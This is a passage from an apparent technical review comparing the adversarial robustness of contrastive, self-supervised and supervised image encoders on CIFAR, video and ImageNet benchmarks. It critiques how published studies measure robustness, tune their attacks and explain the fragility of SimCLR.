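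SupCon's results show that a contrastive loss doesn't always make an encoder more fragile than cross-entropy does. SupCon beat cross-entropy under every attack on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse under all of them except l1 PGD.

Even under matched conditions, SimCLR's natural accuracy was about 3 points below the supervised encoders' on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 7 points below on CIFAR-100. Part of its lower accuracy under attack may therefore come from weaker features in general, and relative drop corrects for this only roughly. The results also include no measure of variation across the five runs, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is hard to judge.

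Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found the same ranking in a separate experiment. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, they trained ResNet-50 encoders on the same two datasets and attacked them with PGD-20. The purely contrastive encoder was the least robust, and adding either cross-entropy or SupCon to the contrastive loss improved robustness.

Ghofrani and colleagues trained every encoder for only 200 epochs, and SimCLR reached 84.3% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for SupCon. SimCLR reached 92.7% in the longer experiment, so after equal training it may have been further from its best performance than SupCon was. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in published ImageNet encoders, but the ImageNet results of Çağatan and colleagues suggest the opposite.

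### Video classifiers

In the CIFAR experiments, the least robust encoder was also the least accurate on clean images. This was not true in video classification. Gupta and colleagues compared a supervised network with two contrastive video methods, TCLR and CVRL, on recognising human actions in two collections of clips, UCF101 and HMDB51. All three used the same 18-layer architecture. The attack in the table is AutoAttack at 1/255.

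| Training method | UCF101, natural | UCF101, attacked | HMDB51, natural | HMDB51, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.4% | 12.6% | 24.8% | 6.2% |
| TCLR | 75.5% | 4.0% | 47.6% | 2.0% |
| CVRL | 60.2% | 3.7% | 35.2% | 1.7% |

On UCF101, TCLR's accuracy was 16 points higher than the supervised network's on clean clips, but only a third as high on attacked ones. CVRL allows a closer comparison because its clean accuracy is within a point of the supervised network's. Low clean accuracy therefore can't explain the fragility of the contrastive video encoders.

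The accuracy gap between the supervised and contrastive networks narrows as the attack radius grows. Under FGSM at 4/255 on UCF101, accuracy was 3.9% for the supervised network, 3.3% for TCLR and 1.6% for CVRL. The supervised networks were also weak classifiers, especially on HMDB51. The description of the video experiments mentions a shared architecture but no matched augmentations or training schedule. These results are good evidence that a more accurate network can be less robust, but weaker evidence that the contrastive loss causes this.

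### False negatives and the even spread of features

Gupta and colleagues trace the fragility to false negatives, which are images of the same class that contrastive training pushes apart. This spreads all images evenly over the sphere of SimCLR's normalised feature vectors. The even spread, called uniformity, leaves the classes poorly separated, so many images lie close enough to a decision boundary that a small perturbation can push them across it.

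As evidence, they measured distances between the features of CIFAR-10 images. With SupCon, two images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as two images of the same class. With SimCLR, the ratio was only 1.19.

The link between false negatives and uniformity has theoretical support. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Wang and Isola that, with very many negatives, the contrastive loss splits into one part that pulls the views of an image together and another that spreads all images evenly. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) studied a loss that avoids false negatives by leaving out negatives of the same class, but doesn't pull images of the same class together.

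Luthra and colleagues proved that if training could place each image's vector freely, in enough dimensions, the best solution under this loss would put all images of a class at one point, with the class points equally far apart. With ten classes, the cosine similarity between any two class points would be −1/9. A loss with false negatives rules out this solution because it penalises images of the same class for being close.

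How much false negatives matter should depend on the number of classes. With C equally common classes, about 1/C of the negatives are false: 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Luthra and colleagues proved that, at a temperature of 1, leaving them out lowers the loss by at most

log(1 + e² / (C − 1))

which is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. If the size of the loss were what mattered, the harm from false negatives should shrink as the number of classes grows.

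The CIFAR results fit this prediction only in part. Under AutoAttack, SimCLR's relative drop exceeded SupCon's by 10.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, but all the relative drops on CIFAR-100 were above 80%, which leaves less room for a difference. SimCLR's disadvantage relative to cross-entropy grew slightly, from 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 5.5 points on CIFAR-100.

A small change in the loss can also change the features a lot. Luthra and colleagues trained some encoders with a version of SimCLR and others with the same loss but no false negatives, then trained linear probes on 100 labelled images per class. Removing the false negatives raised natural accuracy from 86.3% to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.7% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-100, although the bound on the loss is much smaller with 100 classes.

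One possible reason is that a low temperature gives the closest negatives most of the weight, so false negatives can affect training even when they are rare. If 1% of the negatives are false and each counts 55 times as much as a true one, as in the earlier example with a temperature of 0.1, the false negatives make up about 36% of the repulsion.

### What SupCon changes besides false negatives

Unlike SimCLR, SupCon does not push images of the same class apart, and it also pulls them together. Either change could cause the robustness gap between the two encoders.

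Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, help to separate these effects. They trained pairs of encoders from the same starting weights, on the same batches and with the same augmentations. One encoder in each pair used the ordinary contrastive loss, and the other used a version that left out false negatives. They compared the encoders using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar every pair of images is in each encoder's features and scores how well the two sets of similarities agree, with 1 for perfect agreement.

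The two encoders' features stayed similar throughout training, even though their weights drifted far apart. The features were more similar with more classes and higher temperatures. The ordinary contrastive encoder was also closer to the encoder trained without false negatives than to encoders trained with SupCon or cross-entropy. This suggests that much of the difference between SimCLR and SupCon comes from pulling images of the same class together. But CKA doesn't measure robustness, and Luthra and colleagues didn't attack the encoders in either study, so the effect on adversarial accuracy is unknown.

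### Does an even spread imply poor separation?

Gupta and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for why uniformity reduces the separation between classes. They divide the sphere's surface area, A, equally among C classes and treat the distance from a class's centre to its boundary as proportional to A/C. When N images spread evenly, they treat the distance between images of one class as at least proportional to A/N. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a ratio of N/C, which is finite. In supervised training, images of one class can move together until the distance between them approaches zero, so the ratio can grow without limit.

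This argument uses a ratio of areas as a ratio of distances. On CIFAR-10, N/C is 50,000/10 = 5,000, but the measured ratio is 1.19. Dividing a region on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions into n equal pieces reduces its width by a factor of only about n^(1/(d−1)), so with SimCLR's 128-dimensional vectors, each of 5,000 pieces is only about 7% narrower than the whole region. The argument also uses the spacing between neighbours, whereas the measured ratio uses the average distance between all pairs.

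Uniformity alone doesn't determine how well the classes separate. For example, images from two classes can be evenly spaced around a circle with each class filling one half, or with the classes alternating. In the first arrangement, images of different classes are on average about 1.75 times as far apart as images of the same class. In the second, the ratio is close to 1. But even in the first arrangement, some images lie right next to the other class, so uniformity does leave part of the data with little margin.

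The low measured ratio is therefore better evidence for poor separation than the geometric argument, but the ratio can make a class look harder to separate than it is. For a linear probe, spread matters most along the line between two class centres. Luthra and colleagues derived a bound on a probe's error in which this spread dominates and spread in other directions matters less as the number of labelled images grows. In their experiments, contrastive training reduced the spread along this line about tenfold but the total spread only modestly.

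A linear probe can have high natural accuracy even when its margin is small. Suppose two class centres are 1 unit apart, and each class has a total variance of 4, divided equally among 100 directions. Typical distances are 2.83 between images of the same class and 3.00 between images of different classes, a ratio of only 1.06. Along the line between the centres, each class has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the boundary is 0.5 from each centre. If the spread is normally distributed, a linear probe classifies 99.4% of images correctly. But an attacker can change the answer for a typical image by moving its features 0.5 in the right direction, less than a fifth of the typical distance between two images of the same class.

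### Stable features and separated classes

A small margin alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. Nern and colleagues proved that a prediction is safe as long as the attacker can't move the features as far as the boundary. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the boundary in one encoder's feature space and 0.5 units from it in another's. If an attacker can move the features by 1.5 units in the first encoder and 0.3 in the second, only the second prediction is safe. The explanation based on false negatives covers the distance to the boundary but not how far an attack can move the features.

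Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, found that features from contrastive self-supervised learning resist adversarial perturbations better than supervised features do. They also found that the self-supervised features separate the classes less well, which limits how much they contribute to a classifier's robustness.

These findings can be reconciled with the CIFAR results. Contrastive features may move less under attack, but if the classes are close enough together, the smaller movement can still change the prediction. The conclusion about class separation agrees with the measured ratios of 1.19 and 1.98, but the conclusion about resistance conflicts with the broader view that contrastive training makes the features themselves more sensitive.

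Mehlman and Narayanan started from the idea that supervised classifiers use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed in 2019 that such useful but non-robust features explain adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the non-robust features a supervised network uses would also help a contrastive one.

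Li and colleagues made each training image by slightly altering an unrelated image until a supervised network computed nearly the same features for it as for, say, a photograph of a dog. They then labelled the altered image "dog", although a person would see no dog in it. A network can learn to recognise dogs from such images only by using patterns that people don't notice. For comparison, they made a second set with an adversarially trained network, so that these images contained visible, robust features.

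They trained encoders and linear probes on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs. The relative usefulness of a set of features is this accuracy divided by the accuracy of encoders and probes trained on ordinary photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, contrastive | Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
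| Non-robust features | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.645 | 0.074 |

Robust features helped both kinds of encoder. Non-robust features worked well for supervised training on CIFAR-10 but were much less useful for contrastive training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they were nearly useless for contrastive training.

Contrastive encoders seem to rely on different non-robust features from supervised encoders, not on fewer of them. When Li and colleagues used a contrastive encoder to make the non-robust images, a contrastive encoder trained on them reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a supervised one reached only 18.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Similarly, adversarial images transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive encoders.

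Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack at 4/255 to attack encoders trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 0.2% for the contrastive encoder and 0.0% for the supervised one, too low to tell which is more fragile. Training the contrastive encoder on images that contained only robust features barely helped, so it was no substitute for adversarial training. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% when the features came from a supervised network and reached only 1.3% when they came from an adversarially trained contrastive encoder.

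### Removing likely false negatives

If false negatives cause the fragility, removing them should make SimCLR more robust. Gupta and colleagues tested this with Adaptive False Negative Cancellation. For each reference view, the method stops using an image in the batch as a negative if its similarity to that view exceeds a threshold, because it is likely a false negative. Similarity is a poor guide to class early in training, when the features are poor, so the threshold starts at 0.99 and gradually falls to 0.7. The method needs no labels or adversarial training and adds little computation.

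The table compares it with two existing methods designed to improve natural accuracy. FNC removes images above a fixed threshold, along with a set number of the most similar images in each batch. IFND clusters the images and treats those in the same cluster as if they shared a label. All results are for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Natural | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
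|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SimCLR, fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1% | 21.3% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| SimCLR, threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| SupCon | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that their method closes up to 68% of the robustness gap between SimCLR and SupCon. This figure is based on the relative drop in accuracy under FGSM at 16/255. The drop was 86% for SimCLR, 73% with their method and 67% for SupCon, so the method closed 13 of the 19 points. Measured by accuracy under attack, it closed about 63% of the gap under the same attack and 53% under AutoAttack at 1/255.

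The experiment shows that the choice of negative images can greatly affect robustness. Natural accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, so the gain in robustness isn't simply due to a better classifier.

It is less clear that false negatives were responsible. The threshold uses similarity, not class, so it also removes similar images from other classes. A picture of a cat may closely resemble a picture of a dog, and removing that pair weakens some of the strongest repulsion in the loss. Raising the temperature has a similar effect. The improvement might therefore come from weaker repulsion between similar images in general.

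The results for IFND and FNC add to this doubt. Both methods also target false negatives, and they raised natural accuracy by more than 2 points, but their robustness gains were much smaller. If removing false negatives were all that mattered, the methods with the largest gains in natural accuracy should also do better under attack.

The published description is also somewhat unclear about what the method does with the images it removes. According to the text explaining the formula, the method adds them to the positives, which would pull them toward the reference view. Elsewhere, the paper rejects this kind of attraction because early detection is unreliable and mistaken positives harm robustness. This matters because attraction alone could tighten the classes.

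A more decisive test would use the true labels to remove every false negative, as Luthra and colleagues did, and then attack the encoder. The training should not add any attraction. A control could remove an equal number of equally similar images from other classes. If only the first encoder became more robust, false negatives would be the likely cause. Comparing distances between classes with distances within them would also show whether robustness improved because the classes separated better.

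The method also helped encoders pretrained on attacked images, but by less. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 43.1% for RoCL and from 39.8% to 41.3% for ACL. Natural accuracy rose by a little under 2 points for both. The smaller gains suggest that false negatives, or close negatives in general, still have some effect after adversarial pretraining.

### How adversarial training changes the features

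Adversarial training may also reduce the differences between encoders trained with different losses. To study this, Ghofrani and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of their CIFAR encoders. For contrastive training, they summed two versions of the loss with equal weight. One pulls two ordinary views of an image together, and the other pulls a clean image toward a copy attacked with PGD-5 at 8/255.

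After ordinary training, the contrastive, SupCon and cross-entropy networks all produced very different features for clean and attacked images, particularly in the last layers. After adversarial training, the two sets of features were much more similar. Training at a larger radius increased the similarity further, again mainly in the last layers.

This result follows partly from the contrastive loss, which pulls clean and attacked copies together. High similarity also doesn't guarantee robustness, because CKA summarises the relations among many images and can stay high even if a small shift moves each image across the probe's boundary.

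Adversarial training also made networks trained with different losses notably more similar. After ordinary training, they had differed greatly in all but their early layers. Ghofrani and colleagues interpret this as movement toward a universal set of features that doesn't depend on the loss. That would suggest that the difference between SimCLR and supervised training comes partly from training only on clean images.

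The adversarially trained contrastive encoder still differed from the other adversarially trained networks. The similarity between its clean and attacked features dipped in the middle layers, and it was less robust with a standard probe. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with labels reduced the dip and improved both natural and adversarial accuracy. The same fine-tuning changed SupCon very little, perhaps because it had already used the labels during pretraining.

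## Comparing published ImageNet encoders

Pretraining several encoders on ImageNet under matched conditions takes a lot of computation, so researchers comparing methods at that scale usually download encoders released by other laboratories. Çağatan and colleagues downloaded and compared eight ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet. SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive. BYOL and DINO train one copy of a network to match the output of another, SwAV groups views into clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce the correlation between features. The eighth encoder is PyTorch's standard supervised network.

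### Thirty-four attacks on eight encoders

Çağatan and colleagues attacked each encoder through a linear probe with 34 attacks. Eighteen are image-specific, meaning the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image. These include two versions of FGSM and five of PGD. The other 16 are universal, meaning the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image. The table gives average ImageNet accuracy under each group of attacks.

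| Encoder | Natural | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks | Relative drop, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 34.2% | 55% |
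| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 57% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 32.1% | 53% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust than the supervised one. This is nearly true for universal attacks, where six of the seven have higher accuracy than the supervised encoder. Under image-specific attacks only four do, and SimCLR, DINO and SwAV have lower accuracy. Of the two contrastive encoders, MoCo v3 ranks first in the table and SimCLR last.

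The averages weight every attack equally, although some attacks are poor measures of robustness. Two of the image-specific attacks, CW and EADEN, search for the smallest change that causes an error instead of staying within a fixed radius. They reduce every encoder's accuracy to 0.2% or less, but these accuracies don't measure how large the changes had to be. In contrast, an attack that alters a single pixel leaves the supervised encoder with 73.3% accuracy. That attack and two other weak ones, SPSA and TAP, account for more than a third of the supervised encoder's 31.4% average. Under attacks this weak, differences between encoders mostly reflect natural accuracy.

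The order of the encoders also differs between universal attacks. SSP leaves the supervised encoder with 9.4% accuracy and SimCLR with 35.1%, while L4A-base leaves the supervised encoder with 26.7% and SimCLR with 7.8%. A different selection of universal attacks could change the ranking.

The results for Barlow Twins and VICReg may not be independent. Their ImageNet accuracies under FGSM are 42.41% and 42.42% at the smaller of two radii, and both are 18.11% at the larger. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog photographs, their natural accuracy and both FGSM results match to two decimal places. Separately trained encoders would be unlikely to agree so closely, so both sets of results may come from the same weights.

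### Accuracy under attack and relative drop

Whether SimCLR or the supervised encoder is more robust depends on the measure. Averaged over all 34 attacks, SimCLR classifies 32.1% of images correctly and the supervised encoder 34.5%. But SimCLR has lower natural accuracy, so its relative drop is 53%, compared with 55% for the supervised encoder.

Relative drop can make a more accurate encoder look less robust. Suppose two classifiers get the same 690 of 1,000 images right, and the same 320 of those right under attack. Their relative drop is 54%. If one of them also learns to classify 70 difficult images, but loses all 70 under attack, its relative drop rises to 58%, even though it is no worse on any image, attacked or not. Difficult images often lie close to a decision boundary, so this effect is plausible in practice.

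Six of the seven self-supervised encoders have a smaller relative drop than the supervised one, although DINO's lead is less than 0.1 percentage points. Only four of the seven have higher adversarial accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the better measure for choosing an encoder. Relative drop comes closer to measuring how sensitive the features are, but differences of one or two points mean little when natural accuracies are seven points apart.

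### The disagreement with Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues also tested published ImageNet encoders and concluded that contrastive ones are more fragile. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 with SimCLR, SwAV and BYOL, and a supervised ViT-B/16 with MoCo v3 and DINO versions of the same architecture. Çağatan and colleagues write that their findings contradict this earlier work.

The two studies report almost identical FGSM results for the six encoders they share. In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list l∞ radii of 0.25 and 1 without units. Gupta and colleagues used 0.25/255 and 1/255, and the closely matching results suggest that both studies used the same scale. The table covers the smaller radius, and each cell gives Çağatan and colleagues' result first and Gupta and colleagues' second.

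| Encoder | Natural | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.1% / 76.7% | 38.8% / 38.2% | 35.4% / 28.2% |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 74.6% / 74.6% | 39.4% / 39.4% | 39.8% / 32.6% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 68.9% / 69.0% | 24.3% / 24.3% | 26.8% / 10.9% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 75.3% / 75.3% | 24.7% / 23.4% | 26.7% / 11.7% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 76.7% / 76.7% | 46.7% / 46.7% | 45.1% / 39.9% |
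| DINO ViT-B | 78.0% / 78.0% | 58.4% / 58.4% | 57.9% / 58.0% |

Both studies therefore find that SimCLR and SwAV are about 14 points less accurate than the supervised ResNet-50 under FGSM, and that BYOL is about level with it. They reach opposite main conclusions largely because of the other encoders they tested and how they combined the attacks.

Çağatan and colleagues added four ResNet-50 encoders. Under the same FGSM attack, MoCo v3 scored 42.7%, and Barlow Twins and VICReg both scored 42.4%, all above the supervised encoder's 38.8%. DINO scored 24.7%, about the same as SimCLR. Gupta and colleagues had tested MoCo v3 and DINO only as transformers. Their supervised transformer scored 61.4% under FGSM, well above MoCo v3 and slightly above DINO. Çağatan and colleagues did not test a supervised transformer.

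Universal attacks account for much of the remaining difference. Under image-specific attacks, the average relative drop is 61% for SimCLR and 59% for the supervised encoder, the same direction as Gupta and colleagues found. Under universal attacks, the drop is 44% for SimCLR and 50% for the supervised encoder, so SimCLR has the smaller drop when both groups are averaged.

The PGD results differ more. In the tests by Çağatan and colleagues, SimCLR's accuracy was 26.8% under 40-step PGD but 24.3% under FGSM, a sign that PGD was poorly tuned. The supplement doesn't give the step size. If each step were at least twice the radius, it would push nearly every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, and PGD couldn't make the small corrections that normally give it an advantage. The weaker attack also narrows the gap between the encoders. SimCLR's relative drop exceeds the supervised encoder's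 by 8 points in the results of Çağatan and colleagues and by 21 in those of Gupta and colleagues.

However, neither attack suite was stronger in every comparison. At an l2 radius of 0.5, PGD reduced the supervised encoder's accuracy to 1.9% in the newer study and 11.3% in the older one.

Gupta and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, which Çağatan and colleagues did not. At 0.25/255, accuracy was 16.2% for the supervised ResNet-50 and 17.3% for BYOL, well above SimCLR's 4.4%. Among the transformers, it was 47.0% for the supervised encoder and 27.9% for MoCo v3, both behind DINO. SimCLR was also fragile on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Its average relative drop there was 33% larger than the supervised encoder's, while BYOL did about as well as the supervised encoder.

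SimCLR's fragility on ImageNet is therefore well supported, but the broader claim that contrastive encoders are fragile is not. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fragility to false negatives, but MoCo v3 also trains with them, and its ResNet-50 outperformed the supervised encoder under FGSM and all five versions of PGD. DINO uses no negatives, yet its ResNet-50 was as fragile as SimCLR under FGSM. Neither study ran AutoAttack on the MoCo v3 ResNet-50, the test that would do the most to settle their disagreement.

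### Loss, augmentation and training length

MoCo v3 and SimCLR use the same kind of contrastive loss, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. Çağatan and colleagues examined earlier versions of MoCo to find the cause. MoCo v1 takes its negatives from a queue of stored features, which it computes with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. MoCo v2 adds a nonlinear projection head and stronger augmentation. MoCo v3 drops the queue, adds a second small network called a prediction head, and trains on larger batches. The FGSM radius in the table is 0.25/255.

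| Encoder | Natural | FGSM | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | Relative drop, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 15.9% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 52% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 38.9% | 30.7% | 41.4% | 48% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 42.7% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 46% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 53% |

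Most of the improvement from MoCo v1 to v2 was against universal attacks, and most of the improvement from v2 to v3 was against FGSM and other image-specific attacks. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the first improvement mainly to the projection head and the second to the prediction head and larger batches. They also suggest that the slowly changing copy of the encoder helps. But v1 and v2 have one too, and v1 is the least robust encoder in the table, so the copy can't be enough on its own.

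SimCLR and MoCo v3 after 100 epochs have the same natural accuracy, but under FGSM, MoCo v3 classifies 38.9% of images correctly and SimCLR 24.3%. Both also use negatives, so neither natural accuracy nor the use of negatives can explain the gap. Differences in augmentation, batch size, prediction head or training length might explain it.

Several versions of BYOL give some idea of how much augmentation matters. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the standard version has a relative drop of 47%, compared with 55% for a version trained with only cropping and colour changes and 63% for one trained without colour distortion. The last is close to SimCLR's 65%, so changing the augmentation can make as much difference as changing the method. Çağatan and colleagues call the effect of augmentation modest because they average over all image-specific attacks, which shrinks the range to between 56% and 60%. Batch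 size matters less. BYOL trained with batches of 128 images has a drop of 49% under FGSM.

SwAV and MoCo v3 both lost a smaller share of their accuracy under FGSM after longer training. Going from 100 to 800 epochs raised SwAV's accuracy under FGSM from 18.1% to 24.7% and lowered its relative drop from 75% to 67%. Going from 100 to 1,000 epochs lowered MoCo v3's relative drop only from 44% to 43%.

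Comparing published encoders can't separate the effects of loss, augmentations, batch size and schedule, because each encoder's developers chose them together. If one method uses better augmentations and a longer schedule, researchers surveying the encoders may attribute its result to the loss. Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked controlled baselines for augmentation. Even the BYOL versions may differ in training length as well as in the feature under study. Isolating the effect of the loss would require pretraining each method on ImageNet with the same recipe, as Gupta and colleagues did on CIFAR.

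### ResNets and transformers

The effect of architecture depends on the training method. Çağatan and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size and with ViT-B, which has about four times as many parameters. The FGSM radius is again 0.25/255.

| Encoder | Natural | FGSM | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% | 41.9% |
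| DINO, small transformer | 77.0% | 51.4% | 37.8% | 46.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 78.0% | 58.4% | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 42.7% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| MoCo v3, small transformer | 73.2% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 26.3% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 76.7% | 46.7% | 35.5% | 40.3% |

Switching from a ResNet to a transformer of similar size more than doubled DINO's accuracy under FGSM but lowered MoCo v3's by eight points. As a result, MoCo v3 ranks above DINO among ResNets but below it among transformers.

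The results for universal attacks are a poor basis for comparing architectures. Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt several attacks designed for convolutional networks, and some have very different effects on transformers. ASV reduces every transformer to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, but leaves the ResNets with 62% to 69%. The three versions of another attack, FFF, barely affect MoCo v3's ViT-B but reduce its ResNet-50 to between 47% and 57% accuracy. These differences may reflect how well each attack was adapted more than how robust the encoders are.

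### Transfer to other datasets

Çağatan and colleagues trained new linear probes on nine datasets, including CIFAR-10, Pets and images of aircraft, cars, flowers and food, to test whether robustness on ImageNet carries over to other data. Averaged over the nine, the supervised encoder had the lowest accuracy under attack, at 31.2%. SimCLR had 33.0%, despite slightly lower natural accuracy than the supervised encoder, and MoCo v3 had the highest, at 40.3%.

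The eight encoders ranked similarly on ImageNet and the new datasets. The rank correlation between their relative drop on ImageNet and their average drop on the other datasets was 0.93 for all attacks combined and 0.79 for image-specific attacks alone. An ImageNet test is therefore a reasonable guide to how a frozen encoder will rank on other datasets.

After the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation fell to 0.12 for image-specific attacks but stayed at 0.88 for universal ones. Çağatan and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes how a network responds to image-specific attacks but leaves its weakness to universal attacks mostly unchanged. The average drop under image-specific attacks shrank from 60% with probes to 49% after fine-tuning.

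The correlation of 0.12 can be reproduced from the published averages, but it is based on only eight encoders, and leaving out Barlow Twins raises it to 0.50. Readers can't check the averages against individual attacks, because the supplement's fine-tuning tables repeat the same image-specific results for all nine datasets, apparently by mistake. There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning weakens the correlation, but not that it removes it.

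The CIFAR-10 results show the effect of fine-tuning and an exception to the general pattern. The table gives accuracy under attack, with radii in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Probe, FGSM at 0.25 | Probe, FGSM at 1 | Probe, PGD-20 at 0.25 | Fine-tuned, FGSM at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8% | 29.7% | 36.9% | 62.3% |
| SimCLR | 37.9% | 59.9% | 23.5% | 67.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 33.0% | 52.5% | 35.2% | 72.0% |
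| VICReg | 33.0% | 53.9% | 34.6% | 68.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 33.0% | 53.8% | 34.8% | 66.9% |
| BYOL | 31.0% | 50.2% | 29.2% | 67.0% |
| DINO | 27.6% | 52.6% | 22.3% | 77.8% |
| SwAV | 19.4% | 47.5% | 21.0% | 79.9% |

At the smaller radius, the supervised encoder is more accurate than all seven self-supervised encoders under both FGSM and PGD. At the larger radius, it comes last under FGSM. However, the self-supervised encoders score higher under FGSM at the larger radius than at the smaller one, and true robustness can't improve as the radius grows. The scores rise because FGSM always takes its full step, which overshoots here. PGD at the larger radius reduces every encoder's accuracy to 0.03% or less, so the larger-radius results give no reason to prefer the self-supervised encoders.

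The supervised encoder's lead on CIFAR-10 is not typical of the other datasets. Under FGSM at the smaller radius, it had the lowest accuracy of the eight encoders on the aircraft, car and flower datasets and on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. Even on CIFAR-10, it fell from first place to last after fine-tuning, while SwAV rose from last to first.

The advantage of self-supervised pretraining mostly disappeared in tasks that need a larger network on top of the encoder. With frozen encoders, attacks lowered segmentation scores on Pascal VOC by 73% to 78% and person-detection scores by 75% to 85%. The supervised encoder's scores fell by 78% and 79%, respectively.

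### Locating the weakness in the encoder or the probe

A probe can fail because the attack moves the features a long way or because the probe turns a small movement into a large change in the scores. Çağatan and colleagues tried to separate the two using FGSM at 0.25/255. Writing g(x) for the features, f(x) for the class scores and x′ for the attacked image, they calculated a direction ratio D and a magnitude ratio M:

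D = mean of [1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))] / mean of [1 − cos(g(x), g(x′))]

M = mean of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / mean of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

Suppose an attack lowers the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features from 1 to 0.9, and between clean and attacked scores from 1 to 0.7. Then D = 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the drop in similarity is three times as large after the probe. The paper's discussion accordingly treats a high D as instability in the probe, but the caption of the results table labels ratios above 1.5 as dominated by the encoder.

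On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a D of 3.1 and a relative drop of 79%, while SimCLR had a D of 1.5 and a relative drop of 58%. A regression that predicted the drop from D and M explained 71% of the variation between encoders on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, it explained 52% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. These percentages overstate how well D and M predict the drop, because with eight encoders and two predictors, random numbers would explain about 29% of the variation on average.

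The ratios also depend on things that don't affect robustness. Doubling all the probe's weights doubles M without changing any predictions. Adding the same amount to every class score changes D, also without changing the predictions. On ImageNet, M was 3.0 for the supervised encoder and between 7.7 and 17.4 for the others, a difference that may partly reflect the scale of their features. Because all the results come from FGSM, they may not hold for stronger attacks, as Çağatan and colleagues point out.

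They also tested Gupta and colleagues' proposal that encoders that separate the classes better are more robust. For each encoder, they compared distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes with distances between images of the same class. These distances didn't explain the differences in robustness before or after fine-tuning. This weakens the class-separation explanation but doesn't refute it. Average distances don't measure how far an attack can move the features, and a comparison of eight encoders that differ in many ways could easily miss a real effect of separation.

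### DINOv2 and larger MoCo v3 encoders

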